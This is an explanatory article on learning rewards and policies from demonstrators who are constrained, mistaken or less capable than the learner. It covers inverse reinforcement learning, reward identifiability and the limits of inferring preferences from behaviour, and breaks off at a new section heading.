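# Learning rewards and policies from demonstrators who are constrained or less capable than the learner

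## Demonstrators who cannot or do not show what they want

Learning from demonstration teaches a robot or a model a task from recordings of a person performing it, so nobody has to program each step or write down a score to maximise. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of a user who wants an assistive robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The user steers the arm with a joystick, and keeping the cup level means coordinating many joints at once. An expert could do this, but this user can only stop the cup from turning over completely, and some coffee spills every time. The recordings therefore show a person who reliably tilts the cup, and nothing in them marks the tilt as unwanted.

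The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour serves as training data, and the learner is the robot or model that trains on it. A limit is anything other than the objective that shapes what the demonstrator does, such as an awkward interface, a false belief, shallow planning or lack of skill. Because the demonstrator's behaviour reflects both the objective and the limits, it is difficult to train a learner to pursue only the objective.

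### States, rewards and the share of time

Most research on this problem models the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state (the position of the arm, the angle of the cup) and the agent takes an action (a motor command). The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is one run through the task.

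A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, such as minus one for every moment the cup leans too far. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Reinforcement learning methods look for a policy with high expected return under a given reward function.

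People demonstrate tasks partly because they find reward functions hard to write. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else. Both could drive competently, but neither believed he could confidently specify how much weight each factor should get.

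One more quantity does a lot of work in what follows. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The policy's expected return is the sum of each share times the reward for that state and action, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every possible reward function, including one that nobody has written down.

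### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning is the simplest method, and it neither uses nor infers a reward. The engineer splits the recordings into pairs of a state and the action the demonstrator took in it, then uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the action from the state. The trained model then controls the robot.

If training succeeds perfectly, the learner has the demonstrator's policy, including the spill. In practice, it often does worse. A small error takes the robot into a state that the recordings do not cover, where its predictions are poorer and its next error is larger. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) say that cloning tends to need a lot of data because errors compound in this way. More data reduces the compounding but does not correct the tilt.

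### Inferring a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The assumption that behaviour is optimal causes problems when demonstrators cannot or do not show what they want.

A typical IRL method starts with a set of candidate reward functions, such as all weighted sums of cup angle, speed and distance from the table, and a model of how a person with a given reward would behave. It searches for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy for that reward.

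Nobody behaves perfectly, so researchers usually soften the assumption of optimality. The common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a demonstrator with reward function r picks trajectory ξ with probability

P(ξ | r) = exp(β · r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ′))

Here r(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory, and the sum runs over the choice set, which contains every trajectory ξ′ the demonstrator could have produced. β sets how reliably the person picks high-reward trajectories. All trajectories are equally likely at β = 0, and the probability of picking the best one approaches 1 as β grows. If one trajectory is better than another by one unit of reward, the person picks it about 2.7 times as often at β = 1 and about 148 times as often at β = 5. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed a probabilistic method of this type in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for navigation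 and driving data, which they describe as inherently noisy and imperfect.

Even under this softer assumption, the robot learns the wrong reward in the coffee example. Standard IRL includes in the choice set every trajectory that the robot's mechanics allow, including many that keep the cup level. It therefore treats the user as having repeatedly chosen to spill the coffee when they could have kept the cup upright. A reward for spilling makes those choices much more probable than a reward for keeping the cup upright does, so the robot infers that the user wants to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey point out that this happens for any β above zero.

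In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue that IRL normally finds a reward that justifies the demonstrations, although the goal is to learn the intention behind them, which the demonstrator may have carried out poorly. They grant that maximum entropy methods tolerate limited, occasional mistakes, but the learner's performance is still tied to the demonstrator's.

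Ho and Ermon proved that IRL followed by (entropy-seeking) reinforcement learning in the same environment returns a policy with the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator's if three conditions hold: the reward function may take any value at any state and action, the method does not penalize complicated rewards, and the demonstrator's occupancy measure is known exactly. By the argument above, the policy's return then equals the demonstrator's whatever the true reward is, so learning a reward function first brings no improvement. *Generative adversarial imitation learning*, the algorithm Ho and Ermon built on this result, skips that step and trains the policy directly until its states and actions resemble the demonstrator's. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents imitation as matching occupancy measures, with methods differing in how they measure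 the mismatch.

The theorem allows the learned policy to differ from the demonstrator's when the family of rewards is restricted or the environment is new. But the learned policy could then be better or worse than the demonstrator's, so a method needs some way to make it better.

### What feature matching guarantees

Abbeel and Ng had already proved a more practical version of the tie. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as "has just hit another car" or "is in the middle lane". They also assume that each feature is between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. For each policy they compute the feature expectations μ, the expected discounted total of each feature. The policy's return is then w · μ, where w is the vector of weights.

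Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls to some small ε. Last, it mixes the collected policies, drawing one at random at the start of each run, in the proportions that bring the average features closest to the demonstrator's. For the mixture,

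|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ε

for every admissible w, and so for the true one. Abbeel and Ng show that the number of rounds is modest and that a few demonstrations can suffice. On a simulated grid their method approached the demonstrator's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions.

The bound prevents the learner from doing much worse or much better than the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng do not require an optimal demonstrator, only one who is trying to do well, so the guarantee holds for the coffee user. If spillage is among the features, the robot will spill about as much as the user did. One policy in the collection may do better than the mixture, and Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could inspect the policies and pick one by hand. That choice would rely on human judgement that the demonstrations do not contain.

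The guarantee also does not require the algorithm to find the true reward. In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. One style was to keep to the middle lane and ignore all other cars, hitting any that were in the way. The learned controller crashed about as much as the driver had (0.054 on the collision feature, against 0.060), and the weight on collisions came out slightly above zero. Taken literally, that weight would mean the driver slightly liked collisions, when the driver had been indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

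### Cannot, did not know, slipped

So far "limit" has covered very different failings, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Some demonstrators cannot perform the behaviour they want. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes an operator who steers a six-axis arm with a joystick that controls only some of the axes at a time. The operator has to switch modes to move along the others, so the arm travels in slow, separate segments instead of one smooth sweep. The operator chooses well among the actions the joystick permits, but the learner has more actions available. Such a person is a constrained demonstrator, and the coffee user's trouble is largely of this kind.

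Other demonstrators could take a better route, with no interface limiting them, but do not because there is something they do not know or foresee. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider a person who walks towards a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. They also describe Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating at the donut shop. She prefers the café when both are far away but the donuts when they are close, and she did not predict this change.

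Demonstrators also make accidental errors, as when a user who means to push the joystick right pushes it up, but does not repeat the mistake the next time. *Limited or Biased* (2022), which models human investors, divides departures from the best action into random errors and systematic bias. Lack of skill can cause both random errors, such as those from a beginner's trembling hand, and systematic ones, such as always braking late.

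The distinction between constant and random errors matters because more data reduces only the random ones. Suppose the right motor command in some state is a, and each recorded command is a + b + e, where b is a constant distortion from the interface or a habit and e is an independent random error that averages zero. The mean of n recordings approaches a + b as n grows. Averaging a hundred demonstrations shrinks the random error to about a tenth of its typical size in a single demonstration but leaves b unchanged. A cloned policy that outputs the average command can therefore be steadier than its demonstrator. However, random variation averages out only under some conditions. A policy that reproduces the full spread of recorded actions also reproduces the random errors, and if half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into it.

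In IRL, a demonstrator's consistent limitation can mislead the learner more as the data grows. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B has the highest reward, yet the person takes route A four days running. If the reward is already known, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B with high confidence on day five, because it treats each day's error as independent of the last. If the learner has to infer the reward, the same assumption can distort that inference. Suppose the person has a 20% chance of taking route A each day if they want the shortest walk, and a 60% chance if they like something about route A. Each day on route A then triples the odds that they like something about it. These odds grow by a factor of 81 after four days and about 59,000 after ten. If the person takes route A only out of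 habit, the learner becomes nearly certain of a preference they don't have.

Lowering β, which means assuming the person chooses more randomly, only partly fixes the problem. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) tested this on simulated people with systematic biases, including short-sightedness. It found that fitting β before inferring the reward has some use, but that a tuned β cannot always capture a systematic bias. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), modeling a short-sighted person as Boltzmann-noisy badly damaged the inference. Assuming the right type of irrationality, even at the wrong strength, was in many cases enough for a much better result. However, the researchers knew which bias they had simulated, and a learner observing a real person would need some other way to identify it.

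### Knowing what was wanted, or just doing better

Two goals are easy to confuse here. One is to recover the intended reward, such as keeping the cup upright, well enough to act on it with another cup or another arm. The other is to outperform the demonstrator on some measure.

A learner can outperform its demonstrator without inferring what the demonstrator wants. A robot that carries coffee across the table much faster than the user, but spills just as much, has outperformed the user on speed without learning that the user wants to avoid spills. A cloned policy that averages out the demonstrator's tremor also does better than the demonstrator, though it has no reward function. A robot may also correctly infer that the cup should stay level but lack a planner good enough to keep it level. Brown and colleagues connect the two goals by arguing that a learner that knows the demonstrator's intentions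 should, in principle, be able to exceed the demonstrator's performance.

Recovering the intended reward also assumes that the demonstrator has one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this for people in general, arguing that preferences or utility functions alone do not fully capture human motivation and that models of human choice should include people's reasons for acting. Assuming a reward function seems harmless when the demonstrator wants a cup of coffee, but less obviously so when they want to drive well.

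The two goals also call for different tests. Testing whether a learner has outperformed someone requires only an agreed measure, such as completion time. Testing a recovered reward requires the true reward, which is known if a researcher wrote it into a simulator but usually unknown if the demonstrator is a person. Abbeel and Ng, for example, demonstrated driving styles themselves without specifying a true reward. They could report that the learned controllers mimicked each style, but they could not score the controllers against a true reward.

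## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many rewards

The learner cannot work out the demonstrator's reward from their behaviour, because many different rewards would have produced the same behaviour. This is true even if the demonstrator has no false beliefs, plans perfectly and never slips, and the learner knows which actions were available to them and has unlimited recordings.

Take a grid of 3 by 3 cells. The demonstrator starts in the top left corner, can move only right or down, and stops at the goal in the bottom right corner. Every route takes four steps. This demonstrator always walks along the top edge and then down the right-hand side. Two rewards that fit the walk are:

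- Reward A, which gives 10 for reaching the goal and minus 1 for each step.
- Reward B, which is the same except that entering the centre cell costs an extra 5.

Without discounting, the edge route returns 10 − 4 = 6 under both rewards, and no other route the demonstrator can take returns more under either.

### Constant rewards and potential shaping

The least informative reward gives every state and action the same number. Every policy then earns the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. IRL as Ng and Russell defined it therefore always has at least one useless answer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention another, which rewards the agent for doing whatever the demonstrator did in each state and gives zero for anything else. On the grid, it rewards walking along the edge and does not depend on the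 goal.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the fitting reward that most separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives. This excludes the constant reward, but it is only a convention for picking an answer. On the grid, it would favour B over A whether or not the demonstrator minds the centre cell.

A subtler family of alternatives comes from potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

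R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, the discounted potential of the state the agent enters is added to its reward, and the potential of the state it leaves is subtracted. Along a trajectory, these terms cancel in pairs. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same for every trajectory with the same start. The ranking of those trajectories therefore does not change, and neither does the best policy.

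On the grid, suitable potentials are 0 for the start and the goal, 2 for cells one or two steps from the start, and 4 for cells three steps away. Applying these potentials to reward A with γ = 1 produces reward C, which gives 2 for entering a cell in the middle of an edge and 6 instead of 10 for reaching the goal. Every right-and-down route passes through two such mid-edge cells, so all six routes have a return of 6, as they did under A.

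### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward that fits. Occupancy measures give it a simple shape. Write ρ for the demonstrator's occupancy measure and D for the set of all occupancy measures they could have produced. A reward r is feasible if

Σ r(s, a) · ρ(s, a) ≥ Σ r(s, a) · ρ′(s, a) for every ρ′ in D

Each alternative ρ′ contributes one linear inequality on r, so if two rewards fit, any weighted average of them fits too. For example, a centre penalty of 2.5, halfway between A and B, also fits the edge walk.

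There are infinitely many alternatives to compare, but nobody has to check them one by one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give an equivalent test based on linear programming. The reward r is feasible if there is a number v(s) for each state such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) for every state and action, and

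(1 − γ) · Σ μ₀(s) · v(s) = Σ r(s, a) · ρ(s, a)

where P gives the probabilities of the next state and μ₀ those of the starting state. The inequalities make v(s) at least as high as anything a policy could earn from state s. The equation requires the demonstrator to reach that ceiling. (For imperfect demonstrators, Kim and colleagues let them fall short of it by a stated amount.)

The test can't determine which of the rewards that fit the behaviour to use. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, but the uniform reward still passes the test. They warn that a solver may return the uniform reward, depending on how it breaks ties.

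### What imperfect choices add

A demonstrator who always takes the same route shows only that no available route was better, but one whose choices vary reveals more. If the demonstrator took each optimal route some of the time, they would sometimes go through the centre under reward A, so a long record with no visits there would rule A out.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is even more informative. With β = 1, they would take one of the two edge routes a third of the time under A and about 99% of the time under B, so a few walks would be enough to tell A from B. Even unlimited walks would not distinguish A from C, because each of the six routes has the same return under both.

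Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which rewards remain possible given unlimited data from one environment. The policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without altering the average. The policy of a strictly optimal demonstrator leaves more rewards possible, because it cannot rule out any change that keeps the same actions optimal. In states that such a demonstrator never visits, the reward can be almost anything, provided it does not make visiting them worthwhile.

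Cao and colleagues explain the remaining freedom by counting. They assume a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for the randomness (entropy) of their choices. Such a person takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value divided by λ. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one per state, and Cao and colleagues show what they are:

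r(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

Any choice of v gives a reward that produces exactly the policy π. The observer sees how attractive each action is overall, but not how much of that comes from immediate reward and how much from the prospect of better states later.

These results depend on the demonstrator taking every action sometimes, at rates the learner's model predicts correctly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this dependence with a choice between two actions worth 0 and 2. Under an entropy bonus, the demonstrator picks the better action 88% of the time, and an observer can recover the difference of 2. If a squared penalty replaces the entropy bonus, the demonstrator always picks the better action, and the other could be worth any lower amount.

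The ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that most kinds of data they study are good enough if the learner only needs an optimal policy for the environment where the demonstrations took place. The ambiguity becomes a problem when conditions differ from those in the demonstrations.

### Watching the same goal in a second environment

Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward function that gives 10 in the first state and minus 10 in the second has the same average as one that gives 0 in both, so we cannot tell them apart from behaviour. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to the first state, the action earns 10 under one reward function and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards may depend on the next state, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any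 expected value in the new one wherever the dynamics (the probabilities of the next state) differ.

Changed dynamics can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues consider two demonstrators who share a reward but act under different dynamics or with different discount factors. The formula above holds for both, each with their own policy and v. Because r is the same, the two right-hand sides must be equal, which gives a system of linear equations for the unknown values. If the dynamics or discount factors differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which affects no decision. A patient and an impatient demonstrator can be enough, because they weigh the same future differently.

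Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a computable test. There are nk equations in 2n unknowns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1. They tried the test on a grid of 100 cells where moves went astray with probability 0.4 in one version and 0.2 in the other. The test passed, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. It also passed when they changed only the discount factor.

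Some rewards cannot be identified no matter how many demonstrators one observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather. A demonstrator may enjoy a northerly wind, but because their actions cannot affect the wind, this enjoyment never influences their choices.

A policy can still transfer to a new environment when the reward is not identified. In a windy grid with 400 states, observing demonstrators under four wind distributions was enough to train an optimal policy for a different wind distribution, although the reward remained unidentified. In general, this works when watching another demonstrator in the new environment would add no information about the reward. Known features can also help identify the reward. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the full reward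 was not identifiable because productivity varied on its own, but Rolland and colleagues recovered it exactly once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities.

All of this assumes exact knowledge of each demonstrator's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives guarantees for a finite set of demonstrations. Two demonstrators are enough for the learned reward to transfer to any dynamics if their own dynamics differ sufficiently, while one is enough only for small changes in dynamics.

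Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick the environment for each new demonstration. Their method first cycles through the available environments, then asks for demonstrations where the current data are least informative about the parts of the reward that matter there. They prove that part of the resulting loss shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the available ones, so further demonstrations in the available environments cannot reduce it.

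In simulation, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations and measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. These were the results when the training environments all differed strongly from one another:

| Method | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| IRL from a single environment | 0.182 |
| Behavioural cloning from a single environment | 0.151 |
| IRL, cycling through ten environments | 0.032 |
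| IRL, cycling first and then choosing | 0.029 |

Inferring a reward from one environment did slightly worse than copying the actions, which is hard to reconcile with the usual claim that rewards transfer and policies do not. Most of the gain came simply from seeing several environments. Choosing which environments to use mattered more when some were near-duplicates, and in a set of 100 random mazes, a variant that chose from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of cycling through the mazes with 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were out of reach. A demonstrator who wanders evenly around such a maze shows that they are indifferent between the cells they can reach. The experiments used small simulated environments and demonstrators whose degree of randomness the learner knew, so they provide little evidence about people.

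### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the agent's state, not on its actions. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Fu, Luo and Levine argue that if the true reward has this form and the environment meets a condition they call decomposability, then a state-only reward that explains optimal behaviour is correct under all dynamics. They also prove a converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must be state-only.

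Cao and colleagues found the condition imprecise about the role of actions and, on some readings, too weak. With only one action, for instance, the dynamics can satisfy it even though the behaviour contains no information about the reward. Their corrected version for deterministic environments links two states whenever the agent can choose between them from some third state. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x and z also count as linked. For a demonstrator with an entropy bonus, the state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

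The right-and-down grid fails this test. The demonstrator can choose only between cells that are equally far from the start, so reward C could add 2 to every cell at one distance and subtract 2 from every cell at another without changing the walk. Rewards A and C both assign reward for entering particular cells, so assuming a state-only reward does not rule out either one.

### A learner with more actions

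The theorems about second environments keep the set of actions fixed, but a more capable learner has actions that the demonstrator lacked. The closest established results concern constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour return to the two actions worth 0 and 2, and add a safety rule that caps the better one at 75% of the time. The demonstrator would otherwise have chosen it 88% of the time, and now chooses it as often as the cap allows. A learner that knows about the cap can conclude only that the better action is worth at least 1.1 more than the other. The true difference of 2 fits, but so does a difference of 5, which without the cap would lead the demonstrator to choose the better action 99% of the time. A learner that ignores the cap wrongly infers that the difference is exactly 1.1.

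Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward inferred under constraints carries over to slightly different dynamics and to every level of the constraints, including none, only if the learner has recovered it up to a constant. Demonstrations from a single environment are never enough to recover the reward this precisely if it can take any form, but they can be enough if it is restricted to a weighted sum of suitable known features.

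An action the demonstrator never had is a harder case than one they had to ration. Let L be the set of occupancy measures the learner can produce, which strictly contains D. The demonstrations justify comparisons only within D, so the feasible set is larger than it would be if the demonstrator had chosen the same behaviour from all of L. Every occupancy measure in D puts zero weight on the missing actions, so their rewards drop out of every inequality and could take any value without changing the demonstrator's behaviour.

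Now let the learner on the grid also move diagonally, down and to the right, and suppose that a diagonal step costs 1 like any other. The returns are:

| Route | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator's edge route, 4 steps | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Right and down through the centre, 4 steps | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Diagonally through the centre, 2 steps | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| One diagonal step that avoids the centre, 3 steps | 7 | 7 | 7 |

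A learner that settles on A goes diagonally through the centre, which yields 8 if A is the true reward. If B is the true reward, the learner gets 3 instead of a possible 7, a regret of 4, and does worse than a demonstrator with fewer available moves. The opposite mistake leads to a regret of only 1, because a learner that acts on B when A is true takes the three-step route and gets 7 instead of 8.

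Reward C misapplies potential shaping by storing the results as a fixed reward for each cell. A and C are interchangeable as long as the learner moves like the demonstrator. The demonstrator always entered the centre from a cell with the same potential, so C gives nothing for entering it. A diagonal step from the start enters the centre from a potential of 0. The shaping formula would give 2 for that step, but C still gives nothing. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged when the learner recalculates it for each move, but it can change the best policy when the learner stores the results and applies them to a new set of moves.

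The three-step route returns 7 under all three rewards, so a learner unsure which of them is true could still beat the demonstrator. But this assumes that a diagonal step has a reward of −1. A reward function that gives −20 for every diagonal step explains the demonstrations just as well, and under it the three-step route returns −12. If the learner assumes nothing about the new actions, any policy that uses them could be arbitrarily bad, and no policy that avoids them can beat the demonstrator under a feasible reward. The highest return the learner can guarantee is therefore the demonstrator's, which it can get by copying the demonstrator.

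## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from limits

So far, the learner has known what the demonstrator could do and how reliably they chose. In practice, it often has to guess both. On the 3 by 3 grid, four of the six routes pass through the centre. Suppose the learner watches five walks and all of them stay on the edges.

Reward A does not penalise the centre. A demonstrator with reward A who picks among the six routes at random stays on the edges a third of the time, so the probability of five edge walks in a row is (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. Reward B does penalise the centre, so a demonstrator with reward B who chooses well always stays on the edges. The recordings are therefore 243 times as likely under B as under A.

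But the demonstrator may be steering with a joystick that allows only one change of axis per walk. Only the two edge routes are then possible, because the other four need two or three changes. Five edge walks are therefore certain under both A and B, and the ratio falls to 1 to 1.

Suppose the learner doesn't know which joystick the demonstrator used and gives the restrictive one a 10% chance, whatever the reward. The probability of five edge walks under A is then 0.1 + 0.9/243, or about 0.104, and the recordings favour B by a little less than 10 to 1. Further edge walks cannot raise the ratio above 10, because the restrictive joystick would produce an edge walk every time, even under A. To distinguish A from B more strongly, the learner has to find out which joystick was used.

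There is also a third explanation. The centre may be off limits, say because the floor there is wet, and the demonstrator may be keeping a rule that the learner must keep too. If the learner can also move diagonally, the explanations lead to different behaviour:

| Explanation | Probability of five edge walks | Best route for a learner with diagonal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A, free choice of route | 1 in 243 | Through the centre, 2 steps |
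| Reward A, restrictive joystick | 1 | Through the centre, 2 steps |
| Reward B, free choice of route | 1 | Around the centre, 3 steps |
| Reward A, rule against the centre | 1 | Around the centre, 3 steps |

Reward B and the rule produce the same behaviour here but not everywhere. If avoiding the centre took ten extra steps, a learner acting on B would cross it and incur the penalty of 5, but a learner that followed the rule would go round it.

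### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine how bad this problem gets if the learner assumes nothing about the demonstrator's limits. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p, the planner, is a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias, and can also include a joystick's restrictions. If the learner observes the policy π, every pair with p(R) = π is a candidate.

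For the edge walks, the candidates include:

- Reward A with a planner that finds the best route the joystick allows.
- The negative of reward A with an anti-rational planner, which picks the worst route the joystick allows. The worst route under −A is the best under A, so the behaviour is the same.
- A reward of zero with an indifferent planner, which produces edge walks whatever the reward is.
- A reward of 1 for each action the demonstrator takes and 0 for any other, with a greedy planner, which maximises only the immediate reward.

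The indifferent planner fits any reward, so behaviour does not restrict the reward without assumptions about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy the learner adopts, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. A second environment helped when the learner knew how the demonstrator chose, but it does not solve this problem, because a planner can be anti-rational or indifferent in every environment.

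Opposite rewards can explain the same behaviour even when the planner assumed for each is plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a full house, which loses only if her opponent has two particular cards. He has been playing very confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the two cards. Her call makes sense under both explanations, although the two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand.

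### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

Armstrong and Mindermann show that applying Occam's razor, by choosing the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, does not separate preferences from limits. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object.

Take any pair (p, R) that fits. Applying p to R gives the policy π, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to output π. A few more lines turn π into the indifferent planner with zero reward, or into the greedy planner with its matching reward. If c is the length of all these additions, then

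K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair that fits, including the simplest. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available. Turning the true pair into its anti-rational counterpart takes only two changes of sign, so a pair with the opposite reward is about as simple as the true one.

This argument assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy and the environment perfectly, so more data would not solve the problem. The argument does depend on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as finding a maximum or changing a sign are short, and acknowledge that what counts as reasonable is an open problem.

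The constant c also matters more than "about as simple" suggests, because a typical simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of program. If the anti-rational pair needed ten more bits than the true pair, the prior would favour the true pair by about 1,000 to 1. But the theorem does not determine which pair is shorter, and a learner that relied on this difference would depend on an arbitrary feature of the programming language.

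Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this with evidence from psychology, not a proof. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to state the size of every such effect. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, across cultures and even with themselves when the questions come in a different order, so π alone may not determine which ones are.

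They also consider some fixes. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs with low complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes the examples above, but a degenerate pair can still meet this requirement if its planner is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest.

Every working IRL method starts with more assumptions than this. If the learner assumes that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, it can rule out the anti-rational and indifferent planners, but not the greedy pair, which implies that the coffee user wanted every spill. A learner that accepts the greedy pair copies the demonstrator without improving on them. Ordinary competing explanations, such as a restrictive joystick and a dislike of the centre, also remain. They are the more serious practical problem because each describes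 a normal person.

### Predicting people well is not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because neither data nor computation is limited, but he considers it wide open.

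He argues that a perfect model of a person's behaviour only lets a learner imitate that person perfectly. To do better, the learner needs a model of the person's errors, so that it can tell which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard as mistakes. Machine learning normally selects models by how accurately they predict, but a model that treats the spill as a mistake and one that treats it as intended can predict the same spills.

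Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally. He expects the approach to work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that there is always a fact about what people are optimising. A biologist might well say that the human brain optimises reproductive success, but no one wants a robot to pursue that on their behalf.

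With finite data and an imperfect model, the wrong explanation can predict better than the right one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but small errors about how the task leads to the goal could bring it below 99. One could object that real behaviour is more detailed, and that the way a person studies would reveal that they are preparing for an exam. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but point to a counterexample in language modelling. Linguists regard language as tree-structured, yet models that treated sentences as flat strings long predicted the next word better than models based on grammatical trees.

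They divide the possible errors into mistakes about a person's available actions, their information and their long-term plans. The coffee example involved a mistake about available actions. Errors about information are just as easy to make. Someone who keeps forgetting and resetting a password may appear to enjoy resetting it. Someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects.

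For errors about plans, Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation. A person has nine days to do a tedious piece of work, such as writing a paper, and finishing slightly earlier is slightly better. A perfectly rational person would do it on day one or never. This person waits until the last day. They compared two models of the person:

- One allows only random errors. After six days of waiting, it gives a very high probability that the person does not care about the paper. When the person finishes it on day nine, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began.
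- The other also allows hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and benefits disproportionate weight. It never becomes confident that the person does not care.

The better model worked because the researchers had included the right bias among its options. This result shows how much a correct assumption can help, but the learner did not discover the assumption from the data.

### How wrong a slightly wrong model can be

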